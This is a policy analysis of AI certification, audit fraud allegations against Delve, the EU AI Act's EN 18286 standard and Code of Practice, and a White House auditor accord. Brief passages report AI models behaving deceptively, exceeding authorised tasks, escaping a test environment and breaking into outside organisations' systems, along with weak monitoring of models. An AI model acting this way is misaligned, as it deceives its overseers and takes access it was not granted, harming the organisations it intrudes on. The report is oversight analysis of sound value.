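A selection effect could easily explain the safety ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are large, have long-standing safety teams and sell to businesses that ask about risk. Each of these traits makes a company more likely both to seek a certificate and to score well. There are too few companies to adjust for size, customers and earlier conduct at once. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to its broader tests and its work with outside testers, neither of which requires a certificate.

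The ratings and the certificates also cover different things. The institute rates Google DeepMind, whereas Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, office software and Gemini app. Amazon's transparency score covers its models, but its certificate originally covered four AWS services, including one that reads documents and one that transcribes speech.

Comparing transparency scores over time would be better than comparing them once, but the researchers who have run the transparency index since 2023 changed its indicators for 2025 and made several harder to meet. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, so these four have no earlier scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year. The stricter indicators and new companies may explain part of the fall, and the fall gives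 no reason to think that certificates made developers less open.

Some changes at certified companies went in the wrong direction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary safety system began to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta loosened their pledges to pause, and all but Meta are on CEPA's list. The Future of Life Institute adds that the same four gradually reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might not object to either change, because the standard lets a company rewrite its own policies.

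### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

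Voluntary commitments have rarely been shown to change expensive decisions like this one. OpenAI had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by then, but the reports credit the company's own tests and standards. In July 2023, five months before ISO published the standard, OpenAI had promised to test its models.

An auditor could have reviewed the decision, since OpenAI's certificate covers models as well as products. At the next annual visit, the auditor might have asked for the test results and the record of who decided what, and would probably have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI had set a standard, tested the model against it and acted on the result.

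If OpenAI had released the model anyway, the auditor's finding would have depended on whether the company's procedures allowed exceptions, as with the invented coding assistant. Either way, the auditor would not have had to measure how often the model deceived people.

Defenders of certification can reply that a management system exists to produce decisions like this one, which require someone to set the criteria before the results come in and someone with the authority to stop a release that the sales department is counting on. ISO/IEC 42001 makes a company assign such duties, and it may have strengthened the position of OpenAI's safety staff. Checking this would require internal evidence, such as whether OpenAI changed its release rules while preparing for the audit.

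### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

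METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples omitted from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This criticism matters for future models because, as models improve, limited capabilities will stop being a reason for reassurance.

A certification auditor would probably have asked different questions about the same risk report, such as whether Anthropic followed its own method and whether the promised monitoring was running. These questions are worth asking, but a company could answer them all well and still have too little evidence for its conclusion.

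An auditor with METR's knowledge might go further and record a nonconformity, arguing that a method unable to detect some kinds of misalignment cannot produce the valid results the standard requires. Even that auditor would normally judge whether Anthropic met the requirement, not how likely Anthropic's conclusion was to be correct. Anthropic could therefore have passed every audit since January 2025 and still received METR's review.

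METR published its criticism, so customers, competitors and legislators can weigh it, whereas a certification body would have kept most of its findings confidential.

### Ordinary products and smaller companies

The case for ISO/IEC 42001 is stronger for everyday uses of AI that tests of frontier models do not cover. Suppose a clinic uses an AI service to transcribe doctors' notes and the service mishears a dose. An auditor might find the problem by asking who monitors the error rate, how customers report mistakes and what the company tells them about the service's limits, whereas a test of whether a model can break into computer networks would not reveal it. AWS's original certificate covered its transcription and document-reading tools, and neither the safety index nor the transparency index examines such products individually.

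EY's account of Copilot gives similar examples: Microsoft instructs the assistant not to guess at people's emotions when it summarises meetings, and places staff responsible for AI risks within its product teams. Such measures do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they affect many people at work, and outsiders would struggle to check them without access to the company.

Certification may also change more at smaller companies, which are less likely than Microsoft or Google to have an AI risk programme already. Microsoft's purchasing rule applies to suppliers that no rating agency will score. A small supplier might, for the first time, have to record where its training data came from or name someone to handle complaints. But CEPA warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. A company short of money has a reason to look for the cheapest certificate its customers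 will accept.

Microsoft may be best placed to find out whether its rule works. It already requires suppliers to report privacy and security incidents involving data, and it knows which suppliers submitted a certificate and when. It could compare incidents at newly certified suppliers with those at suppliers that chose the separate assessment, before and after each group's first audit. Data incidents are only one kind of harm from AI, and suppliers may not report all of them, but the comparison would cover far more companies than the few developers in the ratings.

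## The Delve allegations: certificates sold to software and AI start-ups

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up, of supplying hundreds of software and AI companies with security audits whose results it had written in advance. Delve denies this, and no court seems to have ruled on the accusation. The audits covered data security rather than AI safety, but the case is relevant to how well auditors are supervised.

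### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

A start-up that sells software to a hospital or a bank usually handles some of the customer's data, so the customer wants evidence that the data will be safe. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, corporate purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report and tend not to check further once they have one. A start-up without a report can lose the sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* that AI start-ups are losing sales for this reason, but the story covers an advertising campaign by Scytale, which sells help with compliance.

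In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) examination, a certified public accountant (CPA) tests how a company protects its customers' data and gives an opinion on the result. The examination covers up to five subjects: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether systems process data correctly. A Type II report covers how well the safeguards worked over a period, such as three months.

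The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards govern SOC 2 examinations, says that SOC 2 is not a certification. Its vice-president Amy Pawlicki says in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a certifiable management-system standard for information security, and certification works much as it does for ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers see less of the auditor's work than they do with SOC 2, because a certificate gives little more than the scope and the dates, while a SOC 2 Type II report lists each test and its result.

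Dozens of compliance-automation firms now sell software that prepares companies for both, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). The software can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves the client from sending dozens of screenshots. Most of these firms can't sign a SOC 2 report because they are not CPA firms, so some refer clients to accounting firms, often small ones.

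These referrals change the auditor's incentives. An auditor in Gujarat who filed an unwelcome report risked losing one client, but an accounting firm that gets most of its work through one software vendor could lose hundreds.

### What the leaked drafts contained

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 to build Delve. The company joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

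In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred of Delve's customers that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been open to the public. An author who claimed to work for one of those customers examined the drafts with help from others. The resulting article appeared on 18 March 2026, as Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* for the magazine *Inc.*

DeepDelver, in *Delve* (2026), counted 575 leaked files, 494 of them SOC 2 drafts and 81 of them forms for ISO/IEC 27001. The table shows how much the SOC 2 drafts had in common.

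| Text in the draft | Drafts that contained it |
|---|---|
| The same sentence about security software on the company's devices | 493 of 494 |
| No security incidents, so the auditor could not test the response to them | 259 of 259 Type II drafts |
| No significant staff changes, so the auditor could not test how the company announced them | 259 of 259 |
| No customers left, so the auditor could not test the deletion of their data | 259 of 259 |

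Any one of these results is plausible for a single small company. But if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 would do so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about two in a million. The sentence about security incidents was also missing the same word in every draft. If the files are genuine, someone almost certainly copied the results from a template.

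Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its business, a network diagram or a signature. One draft had one audit firm's cover and another's licence number.

DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms then signed the reports without properly examining the evidence. This is harder to prove from drafts, because an auditor could correct a draft before signing it. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its final report, found that only the auditor's signature had changed, and reports the same for other companies. DeepDelver names Accorp as the firm behind most of the SOC 2 reports. Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

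The price is further evidence, if DeepDelver's account is accurate. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 for SOC 2, then agreed to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if everything else had been free, $6,000 would have covered only $30 an hour for the specialists. DeepDelver says that the company never received the test and that Delve told it an automated scan would be enough. In Gujarat, too, audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include.

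The evidence is weaker for ISO/IEC 27001, because the leaked files for that standard were forms rather than audit reports. DeepDelver describes a SOC 2 report that another audit firm wrote for a Delve customer, with tests and conclusions specific to that customer. It was therefore possible to use Delve's software without getting a copied audit.

### Delve's denial

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the allegations on five points:

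- Delve does not conduct audits or issue reports. Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports and opinions.
- Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of independent, accredited firms, which other compliance platforms also use.
- Similar wording is normal because companies adopt standard sets of controls. Delve uses templates that auditors provide, and does not dictate the final reports.
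- The ready-written board minutes, policies and forms are templates and not fake evidence. Customers are responsible for reviewing, changing and finalising them.
- The software has more than 120 automated integrations, not the 14 that DeepDelver counted.

Standard controls would explain why hundreds of companies list the same safeguards, but not why tests of those safeguards all had the same results. Delve says customers receive a draft before the auditors test anything. A draft that only described the company and listed its controls would be harmless, but the leaked Type II drafts already recorded test results.

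Delve's defence could still hold if the auditors carried out the tests afterwards and corrected any errors in the template. The auditors' working papers would show whether this happened, but they are not public.

The second statement, by Kaushik in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, is more conciliatory. It apologises to customers for the inconvenience and concedes that Delve grew quickly and fell short of its own standard. Kaushik wrote that Delve had already begun removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, halting any automation that touched audit work, putting customers in direct contact with their auditors, and offering every active customer a free repeat audit and penetration test. These steps suggest that Delve was dissatisfied with some of its auditors, but they are not an admission of fraud.

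Kaushik also alleged that the evidence came from a targeted cyberattack, in which an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences, copied internal data and mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. In December, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik had blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public. Both explanations could be true, since an attacker may have copied a file that Delve left open, and under either one the spreadsheet was Delve's own.

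### What made one customer improve its security

DeepDelver's account of working with Delve bears on whether audits change conduct. DeepDelver says their company accepted pre-written policies and minutes of a board meeting that never took place. The process took about four hours, plus two for each employee, or 24 hours for a company of ten.

Some buyers never opened the resulting report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company could not answer honestly without endangering the sale. It did the work properly only after losing several deals, and the work took more than 200 hours.

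If this account is right, the buyers' questions led to a good deal of change and the SOC 2 report to almost none. The survey of certified firms in China, described earlier, similarly found that suppliers implemented a standard more thoroughly when customers monitored them closely.

The account also complicates DeepDelver's claim that customers were unknowing victims, because the author admits that the company knew its policies were inaccurate and kept quiet. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may bear the legal liability themselves.

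### Consequences up to December 2026

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", but Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, according to Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about the investment and later restored the main one.

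Malware infected the open-source software of LiteLLM, an AI company that had obtained two security certifications through Delve, according to the news aggregator AllMind. Simplify's *Delve Technologies* reports that LiteLLM then moved to Vanta, a Delve competitor. The infection doesn't show that LiteLLM's audits were false, since attackers also break into carefully audited companies.

Kaushik wrote that a significant number of customers were working on repeat audits, but gave no figure. The results would help show whether the first reports were accurate. If most customers passed a strict second audit without changing much, the first reports may have been roughly right, regardless of how Delve and the auditors produced them.

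Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called the claims allegations in May. There seems to be no public record of a court, licensing board or accreditation body acting on them by December. Licensing boards could punish the accountants if they found wrongdoing. The Washington State Board of Accountancy, for example, can revoke a CPA's licence or impose a fine. But Delve is a software vendor with no CPA licence to lose, so a case against it would probably have to go through the courts.

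### Peer review of accounting firms

The main routine check on firms that sign SOC 2 reports is peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of a firm's work. Firms in the AICPA's programme need a review once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A firm that passed in January 2025 and began signing hundreds of SOC 2 reports that summer might not face another review until 2028.

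Even a timely review could miss copied reports, because a reviewer who opens only one file may see plausible results without learning that another client's report has the same ones. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs may now pick about five engagements and compare them, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early.

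People in the trade already knew about the problem. In February, a month before DeepDelver's article, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the *Journal of Accountancy* that any five reports of a certain kind would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheap auditors, so O'Brien had an interest in criticising them, but the AICPA later gave its reviewers much the same test to apply.

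It took a leak to expose the alleged problems because SOC 2 reports go only to selected readers. A client normally has its own report, and a buyer sees those of its suppliers, so few people outside the audit firm could compare many at once. The leaked spreadsheet let anyone compare hundreds. There was already a public clue, however, in the security pages that Delve hosted for its customers. DeepDelver examined 322 of these pages, and 321 listed the same 51 controls.

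Peer review also does little about accountants who never enrol. Pawlicki says that these accountants, and unlicensed people posing as CPAs, break state law if they sign fraudulent reports, but someone has to find them first. Buyers who look up an auditor's record may also get unreliable information. New York's peer review oversight committee reported that some posted information was late or inaccurate (New York State Education Department, 2026). However, the committee referred significantly more cases for discipline in 2025.

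The AICPA has also addressed auditors' incentives. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) explains that an auditor's independence is at risk if a software vendor supplies much of the auditor's work, sets the deadlines or sells the audit as part of a package at a price the vendor chose. It advises auditors to decline the work if they cannot remove a serious threat to their independence. The advice is sound, but auditors who depend heavily on a vendor have the most to lose by following it.

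The AICPA has separately proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and KPMG expects the new version to cover AI. Better criteria would not help if an auditor failed to test against them.

### Accreditation of certification bodies

For ISO/IEC 27001, the corresponding safeguard is accreditation. The International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American body, approves certifiers for a four-year cycle with periodic assessments, according to one of its certificates (IAS, 2025). It checks them against ISO's general rulebook and a further standard for information security auditors. In August 2026 it accredited Thoropass, which also sells compliance software (IAS, 2026). IAS's assessors will need to check that Thoropass judges its software customers as strictly as anyone else.

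An older case from Dubai suggests that accreditation bodies can act quickly once outsiders bring them evidence. Two journalists posed as directors of a fictitious electrical firm and bought an ISO 9001 certificate for it. The Dubai Accreditation Centre investigated and withdrew the certifier's accreditation within three months of the story, according to Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance*. As with Delve, people outside the oversight system raised the concerns.

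Sanctions against a certifier don't necessarily alert buyers who hold its old certificates. UKAS, the British accreditation body, says existing certificates remain unaffected when a certifier loses its accreditation, unless it emerges that the certifier issued them incorrectly. Recent entries in ANAB's public list of suspensions give reasons such as "Voluntary", so a buyer can't tell whether anyone doubted the audits.

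Thoropass' *Your Vendor's ISO 27001 Certificate Might Not Mean What You Think* recommends that buyers look up a certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database. This would catch a forged certificate, but not a genuine one from an auditor who had skipped the audit work.

Comparing documents will also become less effective, because a language model can now reword the same invented results for hundreds of clients at almost no cost. Reviewers would then have to repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. They could, for example, ask a client to restore a backup that the auditor had recorded as working.

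### Was any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involved?

All 575 leaked files were SOC 2 drafts or ISO/IEC 27001 forms, so none was an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Delve advertised on AWS Marketplace that it supported both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework. DeepDelver writes that the software covered neither, and that Delve sent customers who wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to outside consultants, who did the work by hand. No public evidence shows how carefully auditors then examined those customers.

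Similar conduct could occur with ISO/IEC 42001, because clients can prepare for it with the same kind of software. It might be harder to detect than with SOC 2, because a customer who receives only the certificate has no list of test results to compare with another company's.

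## The European AI Act standard: voluntary, with legal effect

European law uses a third design. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but if one does, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. The first standard of this kind for the European Union's AI Act is EN 18286, on how providers of high-risk AI systems manage quality. It appeared in July 2026 and gained legal effect in October. The duties it covers don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no evidence yet on whether it changes what providers do.

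### From request to legal effect

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, states most of its duties broadly. A high-risk system must be appropriately accurate, for example, but the Act gives no maximum error rate for software that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and they come about in four steps:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks for standards on particular subjects.
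2. CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, draft them in a joint committee. The draft goes out for comment, and the national bodies vote on the final text.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Companies can start using it, but it has no special legal status.
4. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

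Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. The Commission described its part in the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission made its first request for AI standards in 2023, before the Act had passed, and later revised it. The draft of EN 18286 went out for comment on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025). The final vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, more than three years after the first request.

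Suppose an inspector visits two companies that sell exam-marking software and manage quality equally well. One followed EN 18286, so the inspector must presume that its quality management is lawful unless there is evidence otherwise. The other used its own method, which is allowed, but it must show that the method covers everything the Act requires. Following the standard gives a company legal certainty, whereas an ISO certificate mostly brings extra sales.

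The presumption extends only to the duties that a standard covers, so a company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still break the law by selling an inaccurate system. EN 18286 concerns Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, and was meant to create a presumption for that article, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. However, the European Commission's request describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for AI systems. The Commission's decision to list the standard suggests that it thinks the presumption also applies to Article 17, but a court may have to settle the point.

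### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 tells providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for, among other things:

- complying with the Act, including when they modify a system they have already assessed
- designing, testing and validating the system
- managing data and risks
- monitoring the system once customers are using it
- reporting serious incidents to the authorities
- holding managers and staff responsible for each of these tasks.

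EN 18286 turns this list into requirements for a quality management system, with guidance on how to meet them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard applies to every sector and gives providers a framework for governing, documenting and controlling an AI system throughout its life. EN 18286 is the first of a planned set, and the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging had not yet been published when it came out.

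ISO/IEC 42001 already covered much of this, and several large developers held certificates to it. But it lacks some of what Article 17 requires. BSI (2026) compared the two and found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on a strategy for complying with the Act, including the conformity assessment that a system needs before sale. BSI certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so it had little reason to exaggerate the gap, though it stands to gain from interest in the new standard.

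The Act also differs from ISO/IEC 42001 in scope. As Dhiman points out, the Act's duties depend on what a company puts on the market and how people use it, regardless of how mature the company's management is. A provider can leave a high-risk product out of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by writing a narrow scope statement, but it can't exempt the product from the Act that way.

### Whose risks must a company treat?

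The difference is clearest in the rules on risk. A hypothetical company's software screens job applications. In tests, it wrongly rejects 12% of qualified applicants under 50 and 20% of those over 50. The company had decided beforehand that a gap of up to ten percentage points was acceptable. Its engineers could halve the eight-point gap with better training data.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
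| Whose risks count | The company's own, and those of individuals and societies | Those to people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| What the company must do about them | Compare them with its own criteria and choose a treatment | Reduce them through design as far as technically feasible |
| When it may stop | When a designated manager accepts what remains | When it can judge what remains acceptable |
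| Could it leave the gap at eight points? | Probably | No, because better data would reduce it |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to consider the older applicants, but it may weigh their interests against the cost of new data. The Act gives it much less room to do so. European discrimination law would apply in either case.

The Act still leaves the initial judgment about what is acceptable to the provider. If the engineers could reduce the gap only to four points, the company would have to decide whether that was acceptable. But a public authority, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, can reject a limit for being too lenient.

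### Providers that assess themselves

The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. In seven of them, including education, hiring, credit and law enforcement, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no one else has to examine the system before it goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management against Article 17 and the system's technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

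The eighth area is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces. Here a provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied harmonised standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, in which case it may assess itself. Applying EN 18286 alone is not enough, because it covers the provider's management rather than the system itself. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing assessment, which often involves an outside assessor.

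A small trial gives some idea of what careful self-assessment can achieve. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, researchers used the Fraunhofer catalogue to assess software that recognises emotions from faces, built for an interactive film installation. The original model's data had too little information on race and age to check the model for fairness, so the researchers changed the data and improved the model. The new model was more accurate and met the criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of the catalogue's six subjects they examined. Testing also exposed problems that a review of documents could have missed.

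The researchers had no product to launch, so they lost nothing by finding faults. A company that discovers the same gap in its data a week before release has a reason to examine it less closely. The early Responsible Care code also relied on companies to assess themselves, and its members did not reduce their pollution more than other companies did. Under the AI Act, however, a provider that signs a false declaration breaks the law. How much this deters false declarations depends on whether national authorities inspect providers.

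### Why the dates moved

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in the eight listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as Dhiman reports. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June, about a month before the original deadline (Council of the EU, 2026).

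The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons. The standards were late, and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies and organise conformity assessment. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

This was a reasonable ground for delay. Without standards, a small company selling exam-marking software would have had to interpret the Act's broad wording and defend its interpretation to an authority that might not have existed yet. But the delay also shows a weakness in the design, because the law was supposed to give the standard its influence, but waiting for the standard helped delay the law. Companies that want the law to apply later benefit from slow drafting, and their employees can sit on the drafting committees. The regulation contains no evidence that anyone deliberately slowed the work, and the member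 states were late for reasons of their own.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

EN 18286 is not aimed at the makers of general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude. The Act sets separate duties for them, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest are for models that pose "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet. Instead there is a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

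A company can sign the Code and follow it to show that it complies with the Act. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, but it serves a similar purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, and signatories benefit from increased trust.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list either. The Act still binds all these companies if they offer their models in Europe.

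The safety chapter asks for more outside scrutiny than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because the outsiders test the model itself. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators examine a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process.
- The company cannot find suitable evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

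The second exception is sensible while few people can do this work, but a company that wanted to avoid evaluation could advertise for evaluators on unattractive terms. The developer also selects its evaluators, which creates a risk of audit capture. As with the Seoul commitments, each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable, but the Code, unlike those commitments, requires the company to explain its reasoning to a regulator in a report on each model.

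### Enforcement since August 2026

That regulator is the AI Office, part of the Commission. For the first year it could only encourage companies to comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

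The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. The office expected companies to have signed the Code already or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, and it asked extra questions of those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

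In the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the Code. They voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, drawing on Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

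The Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. If the experts are right, the Act leaves a gap for internal models similar to the one in ISO/IEC 42001.

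### Does legal effect force substance?

The argument in favour is that companies can't set their own goal. The Act names the people a provider has to protect, and a public authority can reject the provider's answer. The information requests offer some early support. Few signatories of the White House commitments could show that they shared non-public information with the government, whereas the AI Office could insist on more when it found the voluntary documents inadequate. American laws that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution also reduced toxic releases, so compulsory management duties can work even when the company writes its own plan.

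But that evidence concerns legal duties backed by public authorities, and it doesn't show that a standard adds anything to them. EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so a provider that wants to do the minimum can use it just to produce orderly files. CEN-CENELEC's claim that the standard "changes everything" is premature because the legal duties it supports are still a year away.

Critics also object that industry writes the rules it will have to follow. Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, which most charities and small firms cannot, and those experts know which rules would be expensive for their employers. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements. Taking part doesn't guarantee equal influence,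 though, and outsiders can't easily tell whose arguments prevailed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission reviews the standard before listing it, which gives some protection against a weak text. The review is more likely to catch a missing duty than a vague one, because a reviewer can compare the standard with the Act article by article but would need to know the technology well to see that a required test was too easy. If the standard is late, the Commission is also under pressure to accept it, since rejecting it could mean another postponement.

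The delay gives researchers time to prepare a better test than any of the AI cases so far has allowed. Many software firms sell both high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and similar tools that the Act largely does not regulate, such as ones for ranking sales leads. If researchers recorded before December 2027 how these firms test both kinds of product, a difference-in-differences comparison could later show whether the legal duties changed how the firms test. To separate the effect of EN 18286 from that of the Act, they would also need to know which firms had followed the standard, and there may be no public register of those firms because providers can assess themselves.

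## The 2026 White House accord: external auditors for six AI companies

The American federal government has mostly left AI developers to regulate themselves, unlike the European Union, which has a regulator that can fine them. But in September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors. They face no penalty for breaking the promise, and they agreed to hire the auditors a month before their own standards for the audits were due.

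### Four layers of control

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

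The accord fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
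2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Half of the signatories had recently reported failures of the kind the first layer is meant to prevent. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

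The accord goes further than earlier schemes in two ways. It covers models in training, which a developer can leave out of the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It also provides for an outside check on a company's controls, whereas in the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised only outside testing of models.

The government announced no way to enforce the accord, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later make the four layers compulsory. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

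### Auditors before standards

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force. The table is based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
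| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last item is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

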